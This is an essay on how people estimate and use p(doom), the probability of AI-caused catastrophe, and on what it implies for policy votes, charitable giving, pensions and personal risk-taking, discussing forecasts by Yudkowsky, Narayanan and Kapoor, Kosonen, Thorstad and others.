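A LessWrong essay calls p(doom) a dumb meme and argues that it is fatalistic. The essay asks readers how likely they are to say "Zimbabwe" out loud in the next minute. An observer might sensibly estimate this, but the readers should just decide whether to say it. Likewise, a single number for doom treats humanity's choices as something to forecast, like the weather. The number also hides the need for caution when it is low only because the forecaster expects humanity to slow down, as in the optimistic forecasts that assume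 a future ban.

The remedy is to state an action-conditional probability, which is the probability of catastrophe given a particular course of action. An ordinary p(doom) is an average of these, weighted by how likely each course is. Suppose a forecaster gives a treaty a 30% chance, and puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 5% with the treaty and 25% without it. Her p(doom) is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 19%. Another forecaster might say 19% because he thinks the treaty would make no difference. A government deciding whether to sign needs to know whether the treaty would lower the risk by 20 points or not at all, and it can't learn that from the 19% figure alone.

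Several readers thought the essay went too far by suggesting that people can't sensibly give a probability for something they influence. One replied that he can put the chance of his saying "Zimbabwe" near zero because he knows he has no reason to speak, and that his p(doom) already allows for his own slight influence. He guessed that for almost anyone, p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between their best possible choices and their worst. Another reader had tried the fatalism argument in person. The other person asked whether he really thought he could change the chance that the world ends by more than a couple of percent, and he admitted that this was a good reply.

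Someone who forecasts a 19% chance of doom doesn't need to account for their own plans for the next decade, because one person's influence can be much too small to show up in the forecast. But a change of 0.01 percentage points means about 800,000 lives in expectation, so that influence can still be the most important consideration when they decide what to do.

Political leaders have a different problem, because their forecasts can affect what they predict. The essay compares a head of state who predicts that rival countries won't slow down to a husband who tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She may conclude that he isn't committed and raise her own estimate, which raises his. A rival government that hears the leader's prediction may likewise conclude that the leader doesn't intend to slow down either.

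### Two rules for bad odds

People who think that doom is nearly certain may find it hard to keep working, even if they accept that a tiny D can justify the effort. On April Fool's Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that they aim for humanity to "die with dignity". The joke was mostly in the title. He measured dignity by the log-odds of survival, so a project earns one "bit" of dignity if it doubles humanity's odds, which is nearly the same as doubling its chances when they are close to zero. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as a change of goal, from survival, which people will almost certainly fail to achieve, to raising the log-odds of survival, which they can do a little every week.

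The log-odds go up whenever the probability does, so the new goal favours the same acts as the old one. Only the apparent size of the progress changes, which is fine for morale but misleading when someone compares work on AI with other uses of their time. One bit raises a survival chance of 0.01% to 0.02%, or a chance of 20% to 33%, and the second improvement saves more than a thousand times as many lives in expectation. In the log-odds model, effort raises the chance of survival most when that chance is 50%. Yudkowsky seems to have taken this into account. He wrote that he had worked hardest, to the point of partly burning out, when he thought the chance was around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

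Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the strategy but finds the name depressing because it reminds him of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Outs are the cards that could still win the game for a player who is far behind. That player will almost always lose by playing safe, and does better to identify the outs and play as if one of them will come. Ladish says that in AI this could mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as research approaches that might work or policies that would gain time.

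Both rules can encourage wishful thinking. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a scheme will work because everyone is dead otherwise. People who do this tend to do it again at the next obstacle. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 3,125. Ladish agrees that an out has to be real, and adds that the rule doesn't justify crazy or violent plans, most of which wouldn't work. But he defends people who work on one necessary part of a plan even though they doubt the other parts will be ready in time.

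He is right that such work can be worthwhile, but its value depends heavily on how likely the other parts are to go right. Suppose survival requires five independent things to go right, and somebody can raise the chance of one of them from 30% to 40%. If each of the other four has an 80% chance, the work adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of survival. If each has a 30% chance, it adds about 0.08 percentage points. Neither writer offers evidence about which expression keeps people working longer, and Ladish acknowledges that some may do better with Yudkowsky's.

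### Votes and other tiny probabilities

Most people accept at least one activity, voting, in which their chance of making a difference is tiny. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated that chance using state-by-state forecasts from a week before the 2008 US presidential election. For each state, it multiplied the chance that the winner would need that state by the chance that the state's vote would then be tied. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

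If the better candidate is worth $100 to each American, a selfish voter gains only a tiny fraction of a cent in expectation by voting, which isn't worth the trouble. For a voter who cares about all 300 million Americans equally, the total benefit is $30 billion. Multiplied by the same chance of deciding the election, that makes a vote worth $500 on average and $3,000 in the closest states.

*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* uses voting and airline safety to argue that nobody should dismiss a one-in-a-million chance as a Pascal's mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from engine failure are much rarer. Pilots still practise for engine failure and plan for it in a briefing before each take-off, even though skipping one briefing would almost certainly do no harm. The person helping the legislator has a 1 in 50,000 chance, which is 20 times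 higher than one in a million, so by the essay's standard it is far too likely to count as a Pascal's mugging.

A single donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe may be small enough to count as Pascalian. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, considers an estimate that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century and that $1 billion of safety spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. At the low end, that spending reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000. A donor who gives $10,000 provides a hundred-thousandth of the money and so reduces the risk by 1 in 10 billion, a level that *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* calls "reasonably pascalian". The same $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation.

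Some philosophers think that people should ignore probabilities below a certain level. Kosonen shows how this could rule out the donation to AI safety. The donor divides the future into three cases: AI causes a catastrophe whatever she does, her money prevents one, or there is no catastrophe whatever she does. If she ignores the middle case because its probability is tiny, she sees no benefit in giving to AI safety and should give to malaria prevention instead.

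The obvious difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that their size depends on whether one counts a single act or many repeated ones. According to the essay on small probabilities, crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. If every risk under 1 in 10,000 is negligible, there is no reason to look. But someone who crosses once a day for 70 years without looking has almost a one-in-five chance of serious injury.

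Ignoring small differences can also make a person's preferences go round in a circle. In one of Kosonen's examples, a donor ignores probabilities below 2% and thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. She has three options:

- *Malaria* saves two lives and leaves the risk at 5%.
- *Pure AI safety* saves no lives directly and cuts the risk to 3%.
- *Mixed AI safety* saves one life and cuts the risk to 4%.

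She prefers pure AI safety to malaria because a difference of two points counts. She also prefers malaria to the mixed option, and the mixed option to pure AI safety, because in each case the first saves an extra life and a difference of one point doesn't count. So whichever option she chooses, there is another she prefers.

Kosonen's main objection to ignoring small probabilities concerns groups. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and 300,000 crews can each make a small sacrifice to fire at it, with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping it. If they all fire, the Earth has a 95% chance of surviving. If every crew ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, none of them fires and everybody dies. To avoid this, people who ignore small probabilities must ask whether the group has a real chance of making a difference, not just whether they do. But then they can no longer dismiss AI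 safety, because everyone working on it together may well have a real chance.

This works only if the chances are independent enough. Kosonen notes that if vast numbers of people pay the same mugger, their combined chance of a reward is no better than one person's, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Some of the uncertainty about AI is like that. If no method can make superintelligence safe in time, every researcher who tries will fail, however many there are. Thinking as a group also makes a person's duty depend on what strangers are doing, perhaps on other planets, and Kosonen admits that she hasn't worked out whose choices should count. But she argues that the case for ignoring AI safety fails either way. If group thinking is right, AI safety passes the test, and if it is wrong, ignoring small probabilities leads to the asteroid disaster. Someone could still accept the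 asteroid disaster in order to avoid ever paying a mugger.

Another reply is that one person's choice is correlated with the choices of similar people. Under evidential decision theory, you judge an act by what you should expect to happen if you choose it, including what your choice implies about other people. If you decide to act on AI risk, people who think as you do have probably decided the same, so under this view you should reason as if you were choosing for all of them. Causal decision theory counts only what your act causes, so it leaves out these correlations. Readers of the fatalism essay disagreed about how strong the correlations are. One thought that they fade quickly as minds become less similar, and another thought that shared origins and communication keep them strong.

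For someone who simply maximises expected value, this dispute matters less than it seems. Suppose your decision to give up a year for AI safety means that 1,000 similar people will do so too. The expected benefit is about 1,000 times greater, but so is the number of years given up. If you care about their time as much as your own, the trade-off is as good or bad as before. The correlation between people's decisions matters mainly to those who ignore small probabilities, since it can raise the chance of success above the level they ignore.

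### When a higher risk makes prevention worth less

All of these calculations treat L, the loss in a catastrophe, as fixed, but it may not be for people who care mostly about future generations. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) argues that a high level of risk usually makes preventing a catastrophe less valuable, because if humanity survives one danger, it will probably soon succumb to another.

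His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of catastrophe, and that every catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it. The gain is

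$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

and the risk cancels out. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, namely half a century of human existence. If the person removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher background risk makes the work less valuable. One point is worth a hundred times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%.

Even under more optimistic assumptions about growth, reducing risk is worth far less when the risk is high. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 49,950v at a risk of 0.2% but only 4.5v at 20%. Without that growth, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century is worth just five-ninths of v when the risk is 20%.

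The model makes a large difference to the case of Kosonen's donor, but it doesn't settle the matter against AI safety. Kosonen counts 13.75 billion lives in a century, assuming that 11 billion people are alive at a time and each lives for 80 years. If the total risk is 0.1% per century, reducing it by 1 in 10 billion is worth about 1,400 lives. If the total risk is 20%, the same reduction is worth about 7 lives. That is a two-hundredfold drop, but it is still more than the 2.5 lives that the money would save from malaria.

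The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad considers a "time of perils" in which the risk is 20% per century for a while and then falls permanently to a low level. The value of removing a tenth of this century's risk is then as follows.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
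| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The person facing the weekend should do a great deal to survive it, while the person facing the year will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short, because later technology will probably be even more destructive. But in a footnote he sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. Many people who worry about AI expect something like this. Anna thinks that catastrophe will follow soon after superintelligence or not at all, so she could believe that humanity has to get through only one such danger. If the danger lasts only one century,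 removing a fraction f of the risk r is worth about frV, where V is the value of the safe future that follows. The gain is again proportional to the risk, so Anna has more reason to act at 25% than at 5%.

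## Is a self-made estimate reliable enough to act on?

Anna made up her 25%, as everyone does who states a p(doom), but these calculations use it as if it were measured. Another person who knew just as much might have said 1%. If equally informed people could differ that much, perhaps nobody should act on such an estimate.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the most thorough case against relying on such figures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in autumn 2026. In their new preface, they say that they approve of forecasting in general and don't suspect forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. (Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast AI progress.) They object that these particular numbers are "not the result of a validated model or method".

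### Three ways to justify a probability

If two strangers said there was an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could answer only with past cases, a theory or personal judgement.

Estimating a probability from past cases, as insurers do, requires a reference class, meaning a set of similar events. For car accidents, choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, the candidates include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that counting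 the deaths AI has already caused would give a very low probability of extinction, but only for present technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to work out how rare the big ones are. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI will need, based on the assumption that it needs about as much as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, the estimates don't cover whether people could control such an AI.

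That leaves judgement as the basis for an estimate. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found much the same speculation that anyone might come up with.

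### Can a good record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough reason to trust someone's unexplained estimate of a very small probability, because no feasible record could show who is good at judging such probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, so she puts a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under logarithmic scoring, which scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the average gap between them is of the order of ε², where ε is the 1% floor. Individual scores vary by chance far more than that, so it takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead.

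This overstates the difficulty, because a fair contest would give both forecasters the same questions. Luck would then affect their scores equally, except on the rare events where they disagree. The number of questions needed falls to about 11/ε², or roughly 100,000, of which only about 1,000 need to concern events with a probability below 1%. Hardly any human forecaster has a record that long. Even someone who did would have earned it on ordinary rare events, and that skill might not carry over to predicting extinction.

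The essay also gives reasons to think that estimates run too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about doom are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict other people's freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a sensible rule for a legislature, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether the danger is higher or lower than forecasters think.

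One of the biases on their list isn't a bias for someone who reasons from expected value. They point out that logarithmic scoring encourages unsure forecasters to report the mean of the probabilities they find plausible, which can be far above the median. If someone finds 0.1%, 1% and 30% equally plausible, the median is 1% and the mean is just over 10%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that means are misleading in such cases, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The person in this example could agree that the risk is more likely than not below 3% and still be right to use 10% when deciding about the treaty, because the one-in-three chance that the risk is 30% contributes nearly all of the expected loss.

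Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is about governments, which owe an explanation to the people they restrict. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. A donor or someone choosing a job doesn't have to justify an estimate to the public, but has no better evidence for it than a government does.

### Small talk, power and star signs

Philip Tetlock dealt with vague experts by making them forecast precisely defined events with deadlines, then waiting to see whether they were right. Harford notes that this doesn't work well when the event is everyone's death. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, such as AI killing a thousand people, because somebody will be around to check them. He also doubts that people who exchange p(doom)s are always trying to predict anything. Forecasts make good small talk, attract attention, and can build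 a forecaster's reputation even when they are wrong. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising his successes.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, is more suspicious still. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she calls many predictions "power plays in disguise". She argues in a talk described by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI (2026) that predictions can also bring about what they foretell by changing people's behaviour. (A frightening p(doom) could equally prevent doom by making people more careful.) In September 2026 The Irish Times quoted her view that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless". She contrasts a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Some of that gap exists because the two forecasts cover different events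 and dates. She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, a judgement she couldn't make if she were entirely clueless.

Yudkowsky, who helped popularize p(doom), wishes people would stop using it. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons. He would prefer action-conditional probabilities, and he notes that people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI will go. He also thinks that people have at best a rough feeling about log-odds, and that turning it into a percentage may distort it. His concern is reasonable, because a probability of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2, and if someone's feeling is off by 2 in either direction, the probability could be anything from 1.5% to 45%.

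Most people also lack training in calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they put at 10% should occur. Yudkowsky complains that p(doom) has become a "weird astrological sign" that people use to show what kind of person they are. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high p(doom) can serve to show commitment to the cause. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, has declined to give an interviewer a figure because he isn't confident in his answer and thinks that asking for one on the spot makes it look more important than it is.

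### A figure that rose with the method

Liam Robins has published unusually detailed accounts of how he arrived at his p(doom), so readers can see where a change came from. His June 2025 post was originally titled *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. He updated it eleven days later, and the show notes of his interview with Shapira give the title as *My P(doom) is 3.38%*.

Robins first worked out a probability from the arguments alone, which was 30.63% in the original version and about 37.5% in the figures he quoted later. He then multiplied it by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were sceptical, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed calm. Together these factors come to 0.09, which gives final estimates of 2.76% and 3.38%. A commenter noticed that with these factors the answer could never exceed 9%, however frightening the arguments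 were.

In August 2026 he raised his estimate to 17.42%, as Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, explains. His reading of the arguments had risen only to 42.22%. With the old factors, that would have given 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from a new method of adjustment. He dropped two of the factors and took a weighted average of his own figure and the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050, with 60% of the weight on theirs:

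$$0.6 \times 0.88\% + 0.4 \times 42.22\% = 17.42\%$$

(New evidence played some part in the change of method, because many AI developers had sounded the alarm in the meantime.)

Robins had called his multipliers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It should multiply odds, but he had multiplied probabilities. Applying the old factors correctly to his 2026 reading gives 6.2%, and averaging log-odds with his new weights gives 4.9%. The same opinions can therefore produce anything from 3.8% to 17.4%, depending on how he combines them. A policy with a threshold of 5%, like the invented treaty, would be worth supporting under some methods but not others. Robins says the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he isn't especially confident in the result.

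His reading of the arguments also depends on his method. He lists claims that would each prevent doom if true, then multiplies the chances that they are false. This can lead to an error that *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* calls the multi-stage fallacy. If each stage has a 90% chance of going wrong, multiplying gives a 59% chance that all of them do when there are five stages, and 35% when there are ten. An argument can look weaker just because it is split into more stages. To avoid this, forecasters must ask how likely each stage is to go wrong given that all the earlier ones have.

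### A figure that rose with fear

In 2023 Holly Elmore gave a 20–40% chance to the worst outcomes, which for her include extinction and the collapse of society. She later raised it to around 60%. She attributes some of the rise to advances in AI and to politics, but most of it to having felt scared and powerless every day in between. She suspects that fear has also raised the estimates of people who have been afraid for longer.

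If she is right about the cause, her feelings can influence the estimate that is supposed to keep them in check. Going from 30%, the middle of her earlier range, to 60% multiplies the odds by 3.5. Suppose the news alone would have justified multiplying them by 1.5. A calm Elmore would then estimate about 39%, and an expected-value calculation that starts from 60% would overstate the danger by about half, however carefully she does the rest of it. The higher figure may also frighten her further and push up her next estimate.

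Other feelings can lower the number. An engineer who enjoys building AI, or whose mortgage depends on it, may find the danger hard to believe and report 1%. Fear isn't always a mistake either, since people sometimes notice that something is wrong before they can explain it. But anyone whose estimate has changed can at least ask which facts changed it, and whether those facts would have persuaded someone who wasn't afraid. Elmore asked, and found that most of the rise in her estimate came from something other than such facts. She would support a pause at either 39% or 60%, because both are far above her threshold of 5%.

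### Unknown does not mean low

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can know the risk, so they recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. They tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development. In a reply on the pair's newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also do well if the risk turns out to be high, since nobody knows what it is. A commenter on LessWrong complained that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay implicitly treats "unknowable" as evidence for "very low".

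The criticism is fair. Only someone with a low estimate of the risk would require a policy to be justified if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk, but that forecast has no reference class either.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander uses the title's phrase for the mistake of treating uncertainty as a reason to feel safe. He criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that society should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee its effects. If astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth, Alexander says, nobody would be reassured by knowing nothing about its purpose. He agrees that reference classes settle little, since one person can point out that a hundred major inventions did not kill everyone, and another that more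 intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors.

Alexander is wrong to add that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Either AI kills everyone by 2036, it kills everyone between 2036 and 2100, or it does neither. Someone who is totally uncertain about all three can't give each of them 50%, because exactly one must be true and the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Total uncertainty therefore doesn't imply any particular probability, whether low or middling.

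Still, people who refuse to give a number have to act as if they had one. A legislator who votes against the treaty because the risk is unknowable votes exactly as she would if she put it below 5%. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that calling a risk "negligible" is already a forecast, only a vaguer one. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to such phrases, their answers varied widely. Numbers don't remove all the ambiguity, though. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that experts were bewildered.

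Stating numbers also lets other people catch mistakes they would miss if someone only said "very unlikely". In one of Hickman's examples, someone puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, but would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those beliefs contradict each other, because a 1% chance of an attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterward is one in 100,000, and that alone is ten times the original estimate.

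Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction than for their p(doom), but that question also depends on an unstated probability. A commenter objected that every policy leaves some risk, and asked whether Yudkowsky meant a risk of 50%, 10%, 1% or zero.

Giving a range is often more honest than giving a single number. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests that most people should say "somewhere between X and Y%", and be no more precise than their beliefs are. It helps if the range is wide enough to reflect their actual uncertainty. Someone at "10%, give or take 2 on the log-odds scale" should say 1.5–45%, even if that sounds less impressive.

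### Acting on an unreliable estimate

Maria, a hypothetical legislator, has to vote on the treaty that costs 1% of L and removes a fifth of the risk of extinction by 2036. She puts that risk at 20%, but forecasters she respects put it at 0.5%.

She could begin by separating two probabilities. Her own view, 20%, comes from her reading of the arguments. Her all-things-considered view also accounts for what others think and how likely she is to be wrong. She should act on her all-things-considered view, but share her own view with people who want to discuss the arguments. If she told colleagues only her all-things-considered view and they combined it with the forecasts she had already used, they would count those forecasts twice.

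How much Maria should defer to others is a matter of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, if they trusted anyone. Robins defers less than he used to, partly because superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Suppose Maria copies his 60% estimate.

She could also keep the whole range from 0.5% to 20% instead of blending the estimates. This is an imprecise probability, a set of probabilities used in place of a single one. She works out each option's expected value under every probability in the set, and if one option is always best, she takes it. If not, she needs a further rule. She could choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, or leave things as they are unless a change would be better under all of the probabilities.

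An activist can follow a precautionary rule without a reliable probability estimate. The usual form requires her to act against any plausible threat of irreversible catastrophe, provided that the measures are affordable. A stricter form, called maximin, requires her to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however improbable that outcome is.

| Approach | Maria's vote | Reason |
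|---|---|---|
| Own view (20%) | For | The treaty saves 4% of L and costs 1% |
| All-things-considered view, ordinary average (8.3%) | For | It saves about 1.7% of L |
| All-things-considered view, average of log-odds (2.3%) | Against | It saves about 0.5% of L |
| Range, highest minimum expected value | For | At 20%, she expects to lose 17% of L with the treaty and 20% without |
| Range, change only if always better | Against | At 0.5%, it saves 0.1% of L and costs 1% |
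| Precaution, affordable measures | For, if 1% of L is affordable | Extinction is a plausible threat |
| Precaution, maximin | Against | Extinction remains possible, and the treaty adds its own cost |

An ordinary average makes sense if Maria thinks that either she or the forecasters have the right picture of AI, and gives the forecasters a 60% chance of being the ones who do. Averaging log-odds fits better if both estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence. A follow-up to the forecasting tournament traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview, so the ordinary average is probably the better choice here, and it favours the treaty.

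The precautionary rules are harder to defend in her case. Under maximin, she would reject almost any measure that leaves some chance of extinction, because she would give something up for it and might die anyway. Under the usual precautionary rule, by contrast, she would sign the version of the treaty with loopholes, which removes only a fiftieth of the risk, as readily as the good one. That rule also wouldn't settle her choice if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions could raise existential risk, because voting either way would then carry a plausible threat of catastrophe.

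Many choices are easier than Maria's because the same act is best across the whole range of estimates. At a p(doom) of 10%, the calm person's offer to help with a bill would save an expected 160,000 lives. If the right figure is 0.1%, it would save 1,600, which is still a great deal for a few months of drafting. A hundredfold error would not change the decision, so this person can stop worrying about p(doom) and check that the bill really would lower the risk.

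## Should the estimate change how you live: savings, career, everyday risks?

The person with the offer to help a legislator can decide whether to accept it even if their p(doom) is off by a factor of a hundred, but they need a better estimate to decide how much to save for a pension. Saving for old age doesn't change the chance that AI kills everyone. Its value depends on whether the saver will be alive to spend the money, and therefore on both the probability of doom and its timing.

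Private plans also require a p(doom) that includes what the forecaster expects governments to do. Mikhail Samin's 80% does, so it is the right number for planning his pension, even though it was wrong for judging a ban on superintelligence.

### A pension

In September 2026 The Irish Times asked why anyone should pay into a pension when there is a more than 10% chance that everybody will be dead by the 2030 World Cup. (Like other papers, it had joined Hubinger's number to Coxon's deadline.) It did no arithmetic, but the sum is short. If P is the probability of extinction within T years, and the danger is the same every year, it reduces the value of money saved for T years like an extra yearly discount of

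$$\delta = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{T}$$

Suppose retirement is 30 years away. At 4% a year after inflation, €100 grows to €324, so its expected value is €324 times the chance that the saver is there to spend it. The last column of the table is for someone who would split a windfall equally between spending now and retirement if AI were harmless. If every doubling of their spending adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should save (1 − P)/(2 − P) of the windfall.

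| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Extra discount per year | Expected value of €100 saved | Share of windfall to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | €324 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.35% | €292 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.3% | €162 | 33% |
| 90% | 7.7% | €32 | 9% |

At 10%, the extra discount is smaller than the fees on many pension funds, and hardly anyone should change their plans because of it. At 90%, someone who saves €100 gives up more than they can expect to get back, and they should cut their saving by more than four-fifths. They should still save something, because the first few thousand euros matter a lot to a person who would otherwise reach old age with nothing.

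The newspaper's 10% covers only the period to the end of 2030, so we can't yet tell which row applies. If the danger ends then, the chance over 30 years is also 10%. If Hubinger's 10% a decade continues for three decades, the 30-year chance is 27%. If the danger continues after 2030 at the same yearly rate as before, the 30-year chance is about 52%, and the saver should put away a third less than they otherwise would.

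People seem to plan less for the future when they expect to die early. In a January 2023 essay on AI and interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite a study from Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy and led people to save more and spend more on education. In another study they cite, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a diagnosis is a much firmer reason to change plans than a p(doom) of 10%.

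### Money in the futures where people survive

The table assumes that if AI doesn't kill everyone, a euro in 2056 will be about as useful as a euro today. Elon Musk thinks AI will create such abundance within a decade or two that nobody will need to save for retirement. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, the economics columnist Schrager (2026), who calls herself an AI optimist, replies that even AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. There is also a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over paid work and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Someone who expects that world should want to own as much as possible beforehand.

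These possibilities can matter more than a moderate p(doom). For a saver who otherwise expects a normal future, a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years lowers the expected value of €100 saved from €324 to €292. If the saver also gives a 45% chance to a world so rich that extra money is useless, leaving 45% for a normal future, the expected value falls to €146. If that 45% instead goes to a world where wages have collapsed and each euro does three times as much good, the expected value rises to €584.

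Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, told Marketplace for *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he wasn't paying into his 401(k), the standard American workplace pension, because he wanted his savings to be more liquid in case of a catastrophe. But in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people can empty a retirement account early in about a week, for a 10% penalty plus income tax. After enough years, the account's tax advantages outweigh the penalty.

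### Ten seconds at a crosswalk

Elliot Callender, the protest organiser at the San Francisco picnic, applies the same reasoning to crossing the road. He told Marketplace that he steps onto a crosswalk while cars are still coming, because saving about ten seconds is worth a 1 in 100 million chance of being hit. He added that the risk wouldn't be worth it if he had a lot more time left.

If being hit means being killed, the expected loss from crossing early is the risk multiplied by the life he has left. With a billion seconds left, or about 32 years, that loss equals the ten seconds he saves. With 60 years left, it is 19 seconds, so he should wait. With five years left, it is 1.6 seconds, so he gains more than eight seconds on balance. His calculation is therefore correct, given his premises.

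But his conclusion depends mostly on the 1 in 100 million figure, for which he gives no source. With five years left, the bargain stops being worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 1 in 16 million. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the risk of serious injury from crossing once without looking at 8 in a million. Even if only a tenth of those injuries were fatal, the expected loss would be about two minutes of life. Callender presumably looks before crossing, which lowers the risk, but he also says the cars are still coming.

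He also needs to be nearly sure of an early death. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that everybody dies in five years, and that he will otherwise live another 55. His expected remaining life is 30 years, so crossing early takes 9.5 seconds off it but saves ten seconds of waiting, a net gain of half a second. At a 10% chance of doom, he loses almost six seconds. The calculation also counts ten seconds of waiting as ten seconds of lost life, although a person at the kerb is alive and can think or look at the sky, and it leaves out any effect on the driver.

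### Two arguments for keeping normal plans

Mowshowitz believes that if somebody builds an AI with general human-level abilities reasonably soon, it will very likely wipe out everything of value. He still tells worried readers to live fairly normally, even if they think doom is probable and close. A normal future could still happen, and people who haven't prepared for it will feel the strain long before it arrives. He says living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month, but not for years, and even the shortest forecasts he has seen leave enough time for people to face the consequences.

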